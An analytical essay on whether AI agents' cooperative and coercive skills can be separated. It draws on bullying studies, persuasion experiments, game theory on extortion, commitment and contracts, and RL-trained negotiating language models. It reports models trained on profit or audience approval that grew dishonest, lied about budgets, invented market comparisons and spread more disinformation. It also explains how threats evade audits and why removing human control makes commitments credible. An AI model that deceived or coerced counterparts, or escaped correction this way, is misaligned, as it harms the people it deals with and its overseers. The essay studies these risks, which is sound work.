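Bullying is closer to coercion than lying about a candy is. In *Social cognition and bullying*, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) tested 193 children aged seven to ten on stories about what characters thought and felt. The children who led the bullying scored higher than their followers, their victims and the children who defended the victims. This result challenged psychologists' once-common assumption that bullies were socially clumsy and didn't realise how much they hurt people. Their companion article, *Bullying and 'Theory of Mind'* (1999), criticised the view that antisocial behaviour comes from a lack of social skill.

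Later work did not support the idea that bullies are generally better at understanding other people's minds. Monks (2000), in a thesis on younger children, found no such advantage. *A Meta-Analytic Review on the Social–Emotional Intelligence Correlates of the Six Bullying Roles* (Imuta, Song and colleagues, 2022) combined 128 studies of 187,454 children and adolescents and found no relation between bullying and theory of mind. Bullies scored lower on empathy, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.22. Children who defended victims scored higher on both theory of mind and empathy, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.32.

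Imuta and colleagues conclude that bullies seem able to understand other people but may lack the motivation to do so. If that is right, a trainer could leave a model's understanding intact and work on how the model uses it. But the studies measured theory of mind with tests and empathy with questionnaires, so part of the difference between the two results may come from how they were measured. The average may also combine two groups of bullies whose scores cancel out, those who manipulate people skilfully and those who react aggressively to imagined threats.

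These studies also recorded how much children bully rather than how effectively they do it, which is closer to measuring willingness than ability. A child who understands others well may bully no more often than other children but do more harm each time. The weak link between understanding and bullying therefore doesn't show that better understanding leaves coercive skill unchanged.

### Persuasion and accuracy in language models

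Language models have become better at deception as they have become more capable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deceptive strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. It also describes work by O'Gara on a game in which players try to identify a killer among them. GPT-4 escaped detection as the killer more often than smaller models did. But the models differed in size, data and training, so these comparisons don't show what caused the improvement.

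Experiments on persuasion give better evidence, because researchers can change one thing at a time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models, which argued for a position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured how far participants' opinions moved, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. They also used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers.

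The researchers tried two ways of making open models more persuasive. They fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 earlier conversations that had been persuasive, and they trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. With the second method, the chat model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Separately, they compared a model told to use made-up information with the same model told to use facts and evidence. All the changes below are in percentage points.

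| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.26, not statistically significant | +4.89 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasion | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Telling the model to fabricate | −0.73, not statistically significant | −2.51 |

Selecting for persuasion made the models less accurate, even though nobody had asked them to mislead. This is probably because people found replies with more factual claims more convincing, and the conditions that produced more claims also tended to produce more errors. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence also made them more persuasive, but with that instruction the share of accurate claims from a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

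Fabrication gave no measurable persuasive advantage, and once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccurate ones made a model more persuasive. A trainer might therefore be able to penalise false claims and keep most of the model's persuasive skill. Neither of the study's training methods included such a penalty, so this is still a prediction.

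Giving the models personal information about participants, such as their initial opinions and the reasons for them, also mattered less than many people had feared, adding an average of only 0.43 points. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) makes a related claim in its title. Planning theory of mind means using an understanding of someone's mind to decide what to say or do next, which is harder than answering questions about a character in a story. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) tests for it with a multi-step persuasion task. If models can persuade without this ability, a model that scores low on such a test may still be persuasive.

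Coercion may depend more on understanding the individual than persuasion does. A political argument full of facts can work on many people, but the threat about the lease would work only on a café with a lease to renew. Participants in the persuasion experiments also had nothing to lose by disagreeing, so the results are good evidence about how models get people to believe them but much weaker evidence about threats.

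### What a correlation across models can show

If the AI models that cooperate better also coerce better, the correlation may only reflect general ability, so it doesn't show that the two skills are inseparable. For example, suppose a model's cooperative skill is g + a and its coercive skill is g + b, where g is general ability, a and b are specific to each skill, and all three vary independently. If g has a variance of 9 across the models, and a and b each have a variance of 1, the correlation is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Training that lowers only b would still reduce coercive skill without changing cooperative skill.

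Hackenburg and colleagues' results include a real case of this kind. Among models that had the same fine-tuning, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining added 1.83 points of persuasion, and larger models also made more accurate claims. But when the researchers selected replies for persuasion, persuasion rose and accuracy fell. Anyone who had used the first pattern to predict how this selection would affect accuracy would have got the direction wrong.

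A low correlation can also mislead. If every model in the comparison understands other agents equally well, understanding can't explain the differences in their scores. The two skills might then look unrelated, even though both would fail if a trainer removed that understanding.

Looking inside a model doesn't avoid the problem, because a researcher who found the same internal activity during both offers and threats would still have to suppress that activity and measure how each skill changes. Ding's team did half of the equivalent experiment with children. They changed the children's understanding but measured only the effect on lying.

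### Communication that favours honesty

A designer can also change how agents communicate, so that an honest agent needs less skill at working out what others are thinking or sounding sincere. In the bread negotiation, the owner hid a preference for early delivery because the bakery might have exploited it. Suppose a trusted mediator fixes the extra charge for early delivery at 20 dollars and asks each side privately whether it accepts. Early delivery is worth 30 dollars more to the café and costs the bakery 10 more, so both say yes. Neither can gain by lying, because its answer doesn't affect the charge.

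Economists call this property incentive compatibility, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest that AI could help design such procedures or act as the mediator. The procedure can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. If early bread were worth only 18 dollars more to the café, the owner would refuse, and the two sides would miss a joint gain of 8 dollars. But the bakery learns only that the café will pay 20 dollars for early delivery, and it doesn't have to ask about the owner's circumstances.

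Cryptography can also limit disclosure. Dafoe and colleagues describe systems that let someone use information for one narrow purpose while the owner keeps the rest private, as when researchers study medical records without seeing them. Verified disclosure can also let agents show that they are reliable without having to be persuasive. A tamper-proof log of past deliveries would help a bakery that delivers on time and expose one that doesn't. Reputation systems that record whether agents kept their agreements have a similar effect, because a good record is valuable and an agent can lose it by cheating.

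These tools favour honesty, but honesty can serve coercion as well as cooperation. A blackmailer who sends the victim a few of the stolen files is making a verified disclosure that strengthens the threat. A reputation for keeping one's word can also make both threats and promises more credible.

There is a stronger case that cheap talk, which binds nobody, favours cooperation, because a listener can ignore it. But the listener needs enough experience to notice when listening does harm, and a clever liar may succeed in a single meeting. Whether ignoring a threat protects the listener depends on what happens after a refusal. If the café ignores the message about the reviews and the bakery gains nothing by posting them, the threat was empty. If the bakery can bind itself to post them anyway, the message is no longer cheap talk, and ignoring it won't help the café.

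## Promises, threats and punishment

An agent that can bind itself to a later action can make believable promises and threats. Allowing only the promises is harder than filtering what an agent understands or says, because every threat includes a promise to hold back if the target complies, and many useful promises imply some consequence if the other party doesn't cooperate.

A blackmailer who tells a café "pay 200 or I will post false reviews" must convince it that the reviews will appear if it refuses and that they won't if it pays. Otherwise the café has no reason to pay, so a blackmailer must be able to make credible promises as well as threats. Likewise, a buyer who tells a bakery "deliver by 6 and I will pay 150" must convince it that it will earn less if the bread is late.

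Dafoe and colleagues treat promises and threats together, describing a commitment problem as an inability to make either credibly. They distinguish unconditional commitments, such as an army burning its boats so that it can't retreat, from conditional ones, which depend on what someone else does. Blackmail requires a conditional commitment, and so does solving the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player does better by defecting if the other will cooperate regardless.

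### What promises and threats cost

An agent that makes a promise bears the burden of carrying it out if the other party complies, while an agent that makes a threat bears that burden if the other party refuses.

Suppose a bakery wants a café to renew its weekly order. It could promise a 10-dollar discount for renewing or threaten to post false reviews if the café leaves. The promise costs the bakery 10 dollars if the café renews and nothing if it leaves. The threat costs nothing if the café renews, but if the café leaves, a bakery that has committed to the threat must post the reviews and risk a lawsuit, at a cost of, say, 30 dollars. If each message has probability q of getting the café to renew, the promise costs 10q dollars on average and the threat costs 30(1 − q) dollars.

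| Chance of success | Average cost of the promise | Average cost of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| 75% | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 90% | $9.00 | $3.00 |

As an agent gets better at making others believe it, its threats require fewer resources and its promises require more. Training that improves credibility in general could therefore push a profit-seeking agent towards threats, even if every training example was a promise.

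The size of the promise or threat matters too. The bakery wastes 5 dollars every week if a 5-dollar discount would have been enough, but it loses nothing by making a harsher threat than it needs, as long as the café gives in. Its only reason to hold back is the risk that the threat fails, since the café might not read the message, or the bakery's software might post the reviews by mistake after a late payment. A careful blackmailer can limit these losses by threatening only a chance of harm. If the reviews would cost the café 60 dollars and the bakery is demanding an extra 15, a one-in-three chance of posting them is frightening enough, and it cuts the expected cost of a failed threat by two thirds.

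The asymmetry also makes threats hard to monitor. A successful promise leaves a payment or a delivery in the records, but a successful threat is never carried out, so the records show only that the agent got a good price. Someone who audits an agent's actions without reading its messages will find coercion only when a threat fails and the agent carries it out.

### Cooperation that rests on a penalty

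Removing an agent's ability to penalise others would also remove much of its ability to cooperate. The Prisoner's Dilemma shows this when the same two players expect to meet again. As before, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one. δ is low if the player is impatient or the game is likely to end soon.

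Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 from then on. To compare the two, we can turn each stream of payoffs into an average per round, in which the current round counts for 1 − δ and the rest for δ. Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4(1 − δ) + 1δ, which means δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3.

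The top of the fraction is what a player gains by defecting once, and the bottom is the difference between the payoff from exploiting the other player and the payoff under the penalty. If A kept cooperating whatever B did, B could get 4 in every round by defecting and would have no selfish reason to cooperate, however patient it was.

A doesn't need any special power of commitment to retaliate this way, because once cooperation has ended, each player does best to defect anyway. The retaliation leaves B with 1 a round, the same as if the two had never made an arrangement. Against that baseline, A is only threatening to walk away, which isn't coercion.

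A can't coerce B in this game, because B can always secure at least 1 by defecting. The standard model of cooperation problems allows hard bargaining but gives players no way to push someone below the baseline. To study coercion, we have to give A another move. Suppose A can also attack, which takes 2 points from B and half a point from A. If A attacks in every round after B defects, B gets 1 − 2 = −1 a round.

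| Penalty after B defects | B's payoff during the penalty | Lowest δ at which B will cooperate for 3 a round |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect for one round, then cooperate again | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both defect for two rounds, then cooperate again | 1 | 0.37 |
| Both defect forever | 1 | 0.33 |
| Both defect forever and A keeps attacking | −1 | 0.20 |

The attacks make cooperation possible with a less patient partner. But they also let A demand that B cooperate forever while A always defects. B then gets 0, which is worse than the baseline of 1 but better than −1. B will accept if δ is at least 1/2. A would rather not attack when the time comes, since each attack lowers A's score by half a point. B will therefore believe the threat only if A can commit to attacking or has a reputation to protect.

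A developer could use this difference to set a rule that an agent may stop cooperating with a partner who cheats, but may not do any further harm. In this game, the rule would prevent cooperation only with partners whose δ lies between 0.20 and 0.33. Outside the game, stopping can itself be harmful, as when a bakery has made a café depend on its deliveries, so the developer would still have to decide what baseline to measure harm against.

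The line also doesn't guarantee a fair division. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* cites a standard result called the folk theorem, under which many arrangements can be stable if a game like this continues for long enough. Most of them give one player more than the other. One is the lopsided deal from the earlier commitment example, in which B always cooperates and A cooperates only 40 per cent of the time. If a coin toss that both players can see determines when A cooperates, the threat to defect forever is enough to hold B to these terms when δ is at least 5/6.

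### One number between extortion and generosity

A player can even fix how the two sides' payoffs relate without the other's agreement. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a family of strategies that do this, called zero-determinant strategies after the mathematics in the proof. Let s_A and s_B be the players' average payoffs over a long game. By choosing how often to cooperate after each possible outcome, A can enforce

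s_A − k = c(s_B − k)

whatever B does. The number c says how many points A gains or loses, measured from the reference level k, for each point that B gains or loses.

With c = 3, one such strategy sets A's chance of cooperating in the next round in two steps. The chance starts at 1 if A cooperated in this round and at 0 if A defected. A then adds 0.1 × (a − 3b + 2k), where a and b are the points that A and B have just received. Over a long game, A's average chance of cooperating next must equal the share of rounds in which A cooperates, because both describe the same behaviour. The added part must therefore average zero, so s_A − 3s_B + 2k = 0. Rearranging this gives the equation above, whatever strategy B uses.

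Press and Dyson call the strategy extortionate when k is 1, the payoff when both players defect. Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied the case where k is 3, the payoff when both cooperate, and called the strategy generous in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

| What happened in the last round | A's chance of cooperating, k = 1 | A's chance of cooperating, k = 3 |
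|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.6 | 1 |
| A cooperated, B defected | 0 | 0.4 |
| A defected, B cooperated | 0.6 | 1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0.4 |

Raising k from 1 to 3 adds 0.4 to every entry and changes nothing else. The average payoffs against the two simplest opponents are:

| B's behaviour | Extortionate A: A's and B's payoffs | Generous A: A's and B's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.4 and 1.8 | 3 and 3 |
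| Always defects | 1 and 1 | 0.6 and 2.2 |

Against either strategy, B gains 0.8 by switching from constant defection to constant cooperation. Only the level of B's payoff differs. There is no natural dividing line between the two strategies. With k = 2, A cooperates 80 per cent of the time after B cooperates and 20 per cent after B defects, and a fully cooperative B gets 2.4 while A gets 3.2.

This is strong evidence that the two abilities can't be separated. Any agent that can play the generous strategy can play the extortionate one by cooperating less often, so a trainer can influence only which one the agent tends to choose. "Extortion" overstates the case, though, because B never gets less than 1, so by the baseline test A is driving a very hard bargain. The example shows that one skill can produce both fair and unfair divisions, and the added attack shows how it can produce coercion.

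Press and Dyson also found that if B only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score, it will learn to cooperate and give A the larger share. In ten simulations with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and c = 5, B made small improvements until A averaged 3.94 and B 1.59. This is a simple case of opponent shaping, which means acting so that another learning agent changes its behaviour in a way one wants.

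If B realises that A might change course, B can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' scores, in the hope of getting better terms. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. But if A has fixed its strategy and, in Press and Dyson's phrase, "gone to lunch", refusing won't change the terms, and B can only accept them or lose more.

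Extortion does badly when strategies compete in a population. Two extortioners end up defecting and get 1 point each, while two generous players get 3 points each. Stewart and Plotkin simulated populations in which players copied successful strategies, and found that generous strategies replaced extortionate ones unless the population was very small. When players could try any strategy based on the last round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the most stable generous strategies than chance would predict.

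Those generous players still punished defection. In a large population, a generous strategy can resist every rival only if c is below about 2, so the version with c = 3 is too lenient to last. Lowering c from 3 to 1.5 reduces the share of defections that A forgives from 40 to 18 per cent, and a constant defector's average from 2.2 to 1.55.

### How people use punishment

People will pay to punish others for cheating. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed this in experiments where group members could contribute to a shared fund and then spend their own money to fine one another. Members fined those who contributed little, and contributions rose. But when Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated such experiments in cities around the world, people in some cities also fined generous contributors, and the fines increased cooperation much less. The Cooperative AI Foundation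 notes that social norms can't function without some ability to impose sanctions, so a developer can't solve the problem of misdirected punishment by removing AI systems' ability to punish.

People also punish by refusing to cooperate. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them it was one. Some programs were extortionate and others generous, but both kinds gave the students similar financial reasons to cooperate. The students cooperated in 34.2 per cent of rounds against the extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent against the generous ones. The extortionate programs beat their human partners, but the generous ones earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

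Refusing also cost the students money. Against the harsher extortionate program, a student who cut cooperation by 10 per cent lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Each cent the students gave up took about 2.6 cents from the program, which is close to the ratio in experiments where people pay directly to fine others.

This resistance partly depends on who people think they are facing. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) ran a similar experiment with 256 students, varying the number of rounds and whether the students knew that their opponent was a computer. Generous programs earned more than extortionate ones when the students didn't know. When the students knew, the two kinds of program earned about the same over 60 rounds, but over 500 rounds the extortionate programs earned more, with 2.943 points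 a round against 2.263. By then the students cooperated about equally with both kinds, and some had exploited the generous programs.

The last result raises the most concern about AI agents. A customer who deals with a company's software every week knows that it is a machine and has time to learn that resisting it doesn't help. The students' sense of fairness protected them when they might have been playing a person, but they seem to have expected less fairness from a program. We can't tell from laboratory games with small stakes how strong this effect would be in real negotiations.

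Two other experiments show when human extortioners persist. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players had the power to replace their partners. Those who used it to extort earned 27.1 cents and their partners earned 16.1, while those who didn't earned 22.1, as did their partners. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* added a 10-euro bonus for players who beat their partners. The partners again punished extortion at their own expense, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative. The extortioners earned less than generous players from the game itself and came out ahead only because of the bonus.

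### Contracts that everyone must sign

Agents can use penalties both to support cooperation and to coerce, so some researchers have tried to separate the two uses by limiting how agents can commit themselves. If agents could bind themselves only through contracts that everyone signs, a party facing a bad proposal could refuse to sign.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, tested this idea with agents trained by reinforcement learning. One agent proposes a contract that moves reward between agents depending on what they do. Any other agent can veto it, in which case they play the original game. If all accept, the agents remain free to act as they like, but the transfers happen automatically. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a contract might make a defector pay 1.5 points to the other player. Applied to the payoffs used here, it gives:

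| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| A defects | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Both would sign, because each gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the agents can observe the whole game, have a wide enough choice of contracts and never rely on threats they wouldn't carry out, every stable outcome gives the group the highest possible total reward. In experiments with two, four and eight agents, agents using contracts reached that total in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Contracts also worked in a harder game called Cleanup, where agents earn points by eating apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Selfish agents left the river dirty without contracts, but contracts let one agent transfer some of its reward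 to another for cleaning it. In the most complex games, the agents first had to practise under randomly chosen contracts to learn each one's value.

Language models can use contracts too. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four games in which selfish play hurts everyone, and told each model to maximise its own points. In some trials, the models could propose contracts, vote on them and then accept or reject the winning contract. Other trials used repeated play, reputations or a mediator that chose moves for players who asked it to. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 when everyone cooperates.

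| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Reputation, including the past of a partner's earlier partners | 23 |
| Reputation, with only a partner's own past | 32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59 |
| Mediator | 70 |
| Contract | 80 |

Requiring consent may also make the tool more effective. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie (2005), who showed that players in the Prisoner's Dilemma still won't cooperate when each can commit to payments without the other's approval. Later researchers therefore required players to accept a contract before it took effect. Zhu and Subramanian (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, similarly trained agents to propose future plans and choose whether to commit to them, and reported higher rewards than with competing methods.

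However, consent doesn't ensure that the parties share the gains. In the proof by Christoffersen and colleagues, the proposer takes everything above what the others would get by refusing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A could add a signing fee of 2 points to the contract. Both would cooperate, but A would get 5 and B would get 1, which is the same as B gets without a contract and less than B can get against the extortionate strategy.

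The language models' scores also suggest unequal bargains. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without its reasoning mode averaged 114, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts (2026)* found that language-model agents bargained poorly in asymmetric settings. Real negotiations are often asymmetric, and the weaker party is more vulnerable to pressure.

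### The race to commit first

A system of agreed contracts can't stop agents from binding themselves before negotiation begins. Jesse Clifton warned that agents might race to do this in his 2019 research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems.

Suppose a bakery and a café can gain 100 cents by trading a loaf. If both stay flexible, they split the gain equally. If one publicly binds itself to accept no less than 80 cents, the other does best to take the remaining 20. If both do this, they can't trade.

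| | Café stays flexible | Café commits to 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery stays flexible | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| Bakery commits to 80 | 80, 20 | 0, 0 |

Each side wants to commit before the other does. If they must choose at the same moment and neither has an obvious claim to go first, then in the symmetric equilibrium each commits with probability 0.6. They fail to trade 36 per cent of the time, and each can expect 32 cents instead of the 50 they would get if neither could commit. The ability to commit makes both worse off even though neither coerces the other, since refusing to trade leaves the other side at its baseline. The damage would be greater if each had committed to an attack instead of a refusal.

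The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that more intelligence wouldn't reliably solve the problem. Two capable agents may disagree about what division is fair, and each may have committed to rejecting unfair offers so that others can't exploit it. Human standards of fairness also vary. In the ultimatum game, average offers by Western university students are usually 42 to 48 per cent, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. AI systems trained by different companies might differ as much, and if they had destructive weapons, a rejected offer could lead to war.

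An agent may also acquire such a commitment without anyone choosing it. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, training that resembles evolution could favour agents that reject low offers, or a model could copy the habit from people. A trained model whose behaviour no longer changes is like Press and Dyson's player who has fixed a strategy and gone to lunch. If the other side knows how the model will behave and can't reach anyone who could change it, the model's training works as a one-sided commitment.

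*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene. Companies that want their agents to bargain hard therefore have a reason to give up control over them. If such an agent commits to something by mistake, nobody can correct it, and in a large network one triggered commitment may set off others.

### When a signature is enough

Agreed penalties avoid the problem with threats only if refusing to sign is safe. Suppose the bakery first commits to posting false reviews unless the café signs a contract at $2.30 a loaf, 30 cents more than a loaf is worth to the café. The café signs because it would lose more from the reviews than from overpaying for bread. Even if the contract contains only a price, a delivery time and a reasonable penalty for breach, the bakery coerced the café by threatening to harm it if it refused to sign.

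Christoffersen and colleagues found a related weakness in their own system. Their result holds only if a single agent can propose contracts. If several can, an agent may use one contract to improve what it would get by rejecting the next, and the group may no longer reach the best total. A veto guarantees an agent only what it would get by rejecting the contract, so agents have a reason to compete over that outcome.

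Contracts therefore separate cooperation from coercion only when something else prevents one-sided threats. A marketplace could partly prevent these threats by running agents on hardware that honours only jointly signed commitments and by refusing to enforce contracts signed under threat. But these protections belong to the marketplace, not the model, so the same model could still make threats by email.

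A complete ban on one-sided commitments would also take away a defence against threats. If the bakery knows that the café never pays blackmailers, it has little reason to threaten the café, but the ban would cover this policy because the café adopts it without the bakery's agreement. Surrogate goals, which draw threats away from what an agent's user cares about, also require the agent to commit in advance. The marketplace would have to allow commitments to resist threats while blocking commitments to make them, but a bakery that refuses every price below 1.80 will say that it is only resisting pressure from the café.

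## Choosing the training tasks and the reward

Marketplace rules can't restrain an agent elsewhere, so a developer who wants the model to show restraint outside the marketplace has to train it to, starting with the choice of games and rewards. But reinforcement learning can encourage behaviour the trainer didn't intend. The trainer can reward the agent for its own gain, change the payoffs so that cooperation earns more, reward the agent for treating others as they treat it, or subtract points for deception and threats.

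### Paying the agent for its own gain

The simplest reward is the agent's own profit, which is easy to calculate and is what a paying customer wants. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) used it in *Used Car Salesbots?* to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to trade cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, the buyer and seller each sent a message and a price. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The trained agent's reward was its share of the joint gain, or zero if there was no deal.

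Training the buyer lowered the price by about 0.45 of the joint gain. Training the seller raised it by 0.35 or 0.47, depending on the learning algorithm. For the bakery's loaf, where the joint gain is 1 dollar, these shifts would be 35 to 47 cents. With the more effective algorithm, the seller's average price was higher than the buyer's reservation price, so the buyer, which had no bargaining training, would have done better to refuse. It could have refused without losing anything, so this looks like exploitation of a poor negotiator rather than coercion, but it still left the buyer below the baseline.

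The trained agents also became less honest, even though nobody had rewarded lying and the training included a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Another language model, GPT-5.2, graded honesty on a scale from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. An agent that withheld information without misleading anyone scored 2. The trained buyer's score fell by 0.35 and the trained seller's by up to 0.72.

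It is less clear that the dishonesty produced the profit. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested five models without bargaining training. When these models knew both sides' reservation prices, they scored between 1.01 and 1.26 for honesty, yet they usually got less than half the joint gain. Their misleading claims didn't move the price much. A trainer might therefore restore honesty without losing most of the bargaining skill, though Miceli-Barone and colleagues didn't test this.

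When one trained model played both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before, and the two sides' combined gain fell by up to 14 per cent of what was available. A made-up example shows how profit-seeking can cause this. Suppose a seller who asks for half of the joint gain always gets a deal, while one who asks for 70 per cent gets a deal four times in five. The tougher seller averages 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 instead of 0.50, so training favours the higher demand. The buyer's average falls from 0.50 to 0.24, and their combined gain from 1 to 0.80.

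The wording of the messages gave little sign of this. In an example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the model wrote similar bland pleasantries before and after training, but its price moved past the other side's limit. A grader that read only the messages would have missed the change.

Larger models learn to bargain from the same kind of reward. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter buyer on real product listings. It first learned to open with very low offers, which led to deadlock. It then made more reasonable offers, and finally lowered them again while keeping the seller talking. By the end it reached a deal in 92 per cent of negotiations and captured 84 per cent of the joint gain in them. In one negotiation, it had a budget of 56 dollars but falsely told the seller that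 it could go no higher than 30. The seller accepted, so the false claim increased the buyer's reward.

A trainer also has good reason to give walking away a realistic value, because it is the main form of pressure that isn't coercive. Liu and colleagues gave the buyer a reward of zero for walking away, so it had no reason to accept a deal that lost money. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) describes a seller whose penalty for no deal is worse than the least favourable contract. If that seller says it will walk away, it is bluffing, because leaving would always lower its score.

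### Paying the agent to win over an audience

Rewards other than profit can also encourage deception. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) had language models compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The paper then fine-tuned the model on the message that most people preferred. In a second version, it also trained the model to predict what each person thought of the two messages. The table shows how often another model detected a problem before and after this second kind of training.

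| Problem detected | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitch misrepresents the product | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Campaign message contains disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media post contains disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media post encourages harmful behaviour | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

El and Zou report the largest of these changes as a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation, which is correct but sounds worse than the equivalent rise of about 3 percentage points. Llama's social media posts became more accurate, but most of the other measures got worse, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The training also made Llama more persuasive to real people, who preferred its sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

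Dishonesty and success are again only loosely linked. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading while its success with customers barely changed. Small models fine-tuned on text that other small models preferred may simply have picked up a more exaggerated style.

### What bargaining practice teaches

Practice at bargaining also changes how an agent talks. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model using a method called SocialRL. The model practised on six tasks: dividing household items, dividing camping supplies, two kinds of price haggling, negotiating a job contract and scheduling meetings. Its reward depended only on how good the final outcome was for the side it represented. Training a separate version on each task raised the average score from 0.389 to 0.619, equal to that of OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.1.

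The untrained model often revealed information that weakened its bargaining position. In one haggling task, 62 per cent of its opening messages disclosed its highest price or its budget, but almost none did after training. In four of the tasks, Hua and colleagues also counted polite phrases and firm ones, such as "final offer" or "non-negotiable".

| Task | Messages with firm language, before and after | Messages with polite language, before and after |
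|---|---|---|
| Camping supplies | 1% → 11% | 16% → 59% |
| Household items | 2% → 2% | 8% → 36% |
| Price haggling | 3% → 23% | 53% → 51% |
| Job contract | 2% → 43% | 35% → 40% |

An agent can be both firm and courteous, so a grader can't use its tone to judge how much pressure it applies. A final offer isn't coercive just because it is firm.

Some of the trained haggler's arguments were dishonest. About 4 per cent of its messages cited market prices or comparable goods before training, and about 30 per cent did after it imitated a stronger model. The task provided no such information, so the model had made up some of these comparisons. It picked up this habit from imitation, not from the profit reward. A trainer who wants to prevent deception therefore has to check the demonstrations as well as the reward.

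Hua and colleagues also tested each version on the five tasks it hadn't practised. Training on one haggling task raised the score on the other from 0.174 to 0.491, while training on scheduling meetings lowered the score for job contracts from 0.479 to 0.311. Skills carried over most easily between tasks with a similar structure. By analogy, an agent that learned to threaten in one kind of negotiation might also do so in a similar one, but restraint learned while scheduling meetings might not carry over to price bargaining.

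Another experiment is relevant to whether a trainer can teach only the safer parts of theory of mind. The model learned by imitation to infer what the other side wanted, choose a move and predict the response. Its average score over four tasks rose from 0.454 to 0.546, compared with 0.500 when it imitated only the moves. Instructing the untrained model to reason this way lowered its score to 0.353.

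The trained versions that better predicted the other side's next move tended to get better results, but those that better inferred its preferences didn't. This is a problem for anyone hoping to train cooperative skills without coercive ones, because knowing what the other side wants helps an agent find a joint gain, whereas predicting how someone will respond to a move is what a blackmailer needs. The evidence is only correlational, though, and the agents were scored on what they won for their own side. Scoring them on joint gain might have made understanding preferences matter more.

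### Opponent shaping

Press and Dyson's extortioner shaped its opponent with a fixed strategy, but an agent can also learn to shape its opponent. An ordinary learner treats the other player as a fixed part of the game, whereas a shaper accounts for how its moves will affect the other player's next round of training.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, showed that language models can do this. Their method, ShapeLLM, trained a 2-billion-parameter model as the "shaper" against an ordinary learner built on the same model. It works as follows:

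1. The two agents play 20 rounds of a simple game.
2. The ordinary learner adjusts its weights to earn more against the behaviour it has just faced.
3. They play again, until they have completed five sets of 20 rounds.
4. Throughout, the shaper sees the latest moves and a running count of all the outcomes so far, so it can track how the learner is changing.
5. Only after the last set does the shaper adjust its own weights, to raise its total score over all five.

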